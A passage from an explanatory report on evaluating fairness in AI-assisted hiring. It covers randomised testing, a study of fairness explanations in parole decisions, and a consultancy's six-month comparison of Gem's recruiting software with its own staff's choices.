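None of this shows that displaying fairness measures does harm, because the two studies differed in too many ways and nobody assigned participants to them at random. A better test would give everyone the same applications and show the measures to a randomly chosen half. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) comes closer to this. It had the same 48 non-experts make parole decisions under different conditions, to test whether a visual explanation of the model's bias made their decisions fairer. It studied decisions people made with a model's help, so it can't show what a model would learn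 from those decisions.

The shared model's results matter most to a company because its reviewers normally all correct the same system. R-07 might see a preview in which removing the career-break penalty makes the slate fairer, but the model trained on all the reviewers' changes could still get worse. Engineers therefore need to test the combined model before releasing it, even if every reviewer was satisfied with the preview.

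### A company's own account

IT Brew's *How to ensure AI tools aren’t filtering out good IT candidates* describes how the consultancy West Monroe tested recruiting software from Gem. For six months, West Monroe compared the candidates the software found with those its staff chose by hand. The software had left out people the staff preferred, so West Monroe worked with Gem to adjust the algorithm to match the consultancy's standards.

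This is useful evidence that a customer can get a supplier to change its software, at least when the supplier is small, but weak evidence that the software improved. The account comes from West Monroe's chief people officer and includes no figures on fairness, interviews or hires. The aim was to match the reviewers' preferences, so the adjusted software could have copied their prejudices and still passed the test. West Monroe runs similar tests twice a year, and it could learn more from the next one by keeping the unadjusted version for a random half of its vacancies.
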